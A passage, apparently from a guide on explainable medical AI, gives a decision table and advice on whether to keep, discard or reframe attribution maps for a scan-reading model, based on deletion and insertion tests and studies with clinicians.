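| Clearly better than controls | No benefit | Keep the map for developers and safety reviewers |
| No better than controls | Better decisions | Present it as an aid to finding lesions, not as the model's reasons, and check how well it locates them |
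| No better than controls | No benefit | Discard the map |

Many attribution maps may belong in the second row. Maps that don't help a radiologist read a single scan can still show a reviewer that a model marks chest drains in hundreds of patients. If maps make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, as in the worked example, the developer should not show them to clinicians, however faithful the maps are.

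A new version of the model needs new deletion and insertion tests. The study with clinicians needs repeating when the display changes, a different group of people starts using the software, or the model starts to make different kinds of errors.
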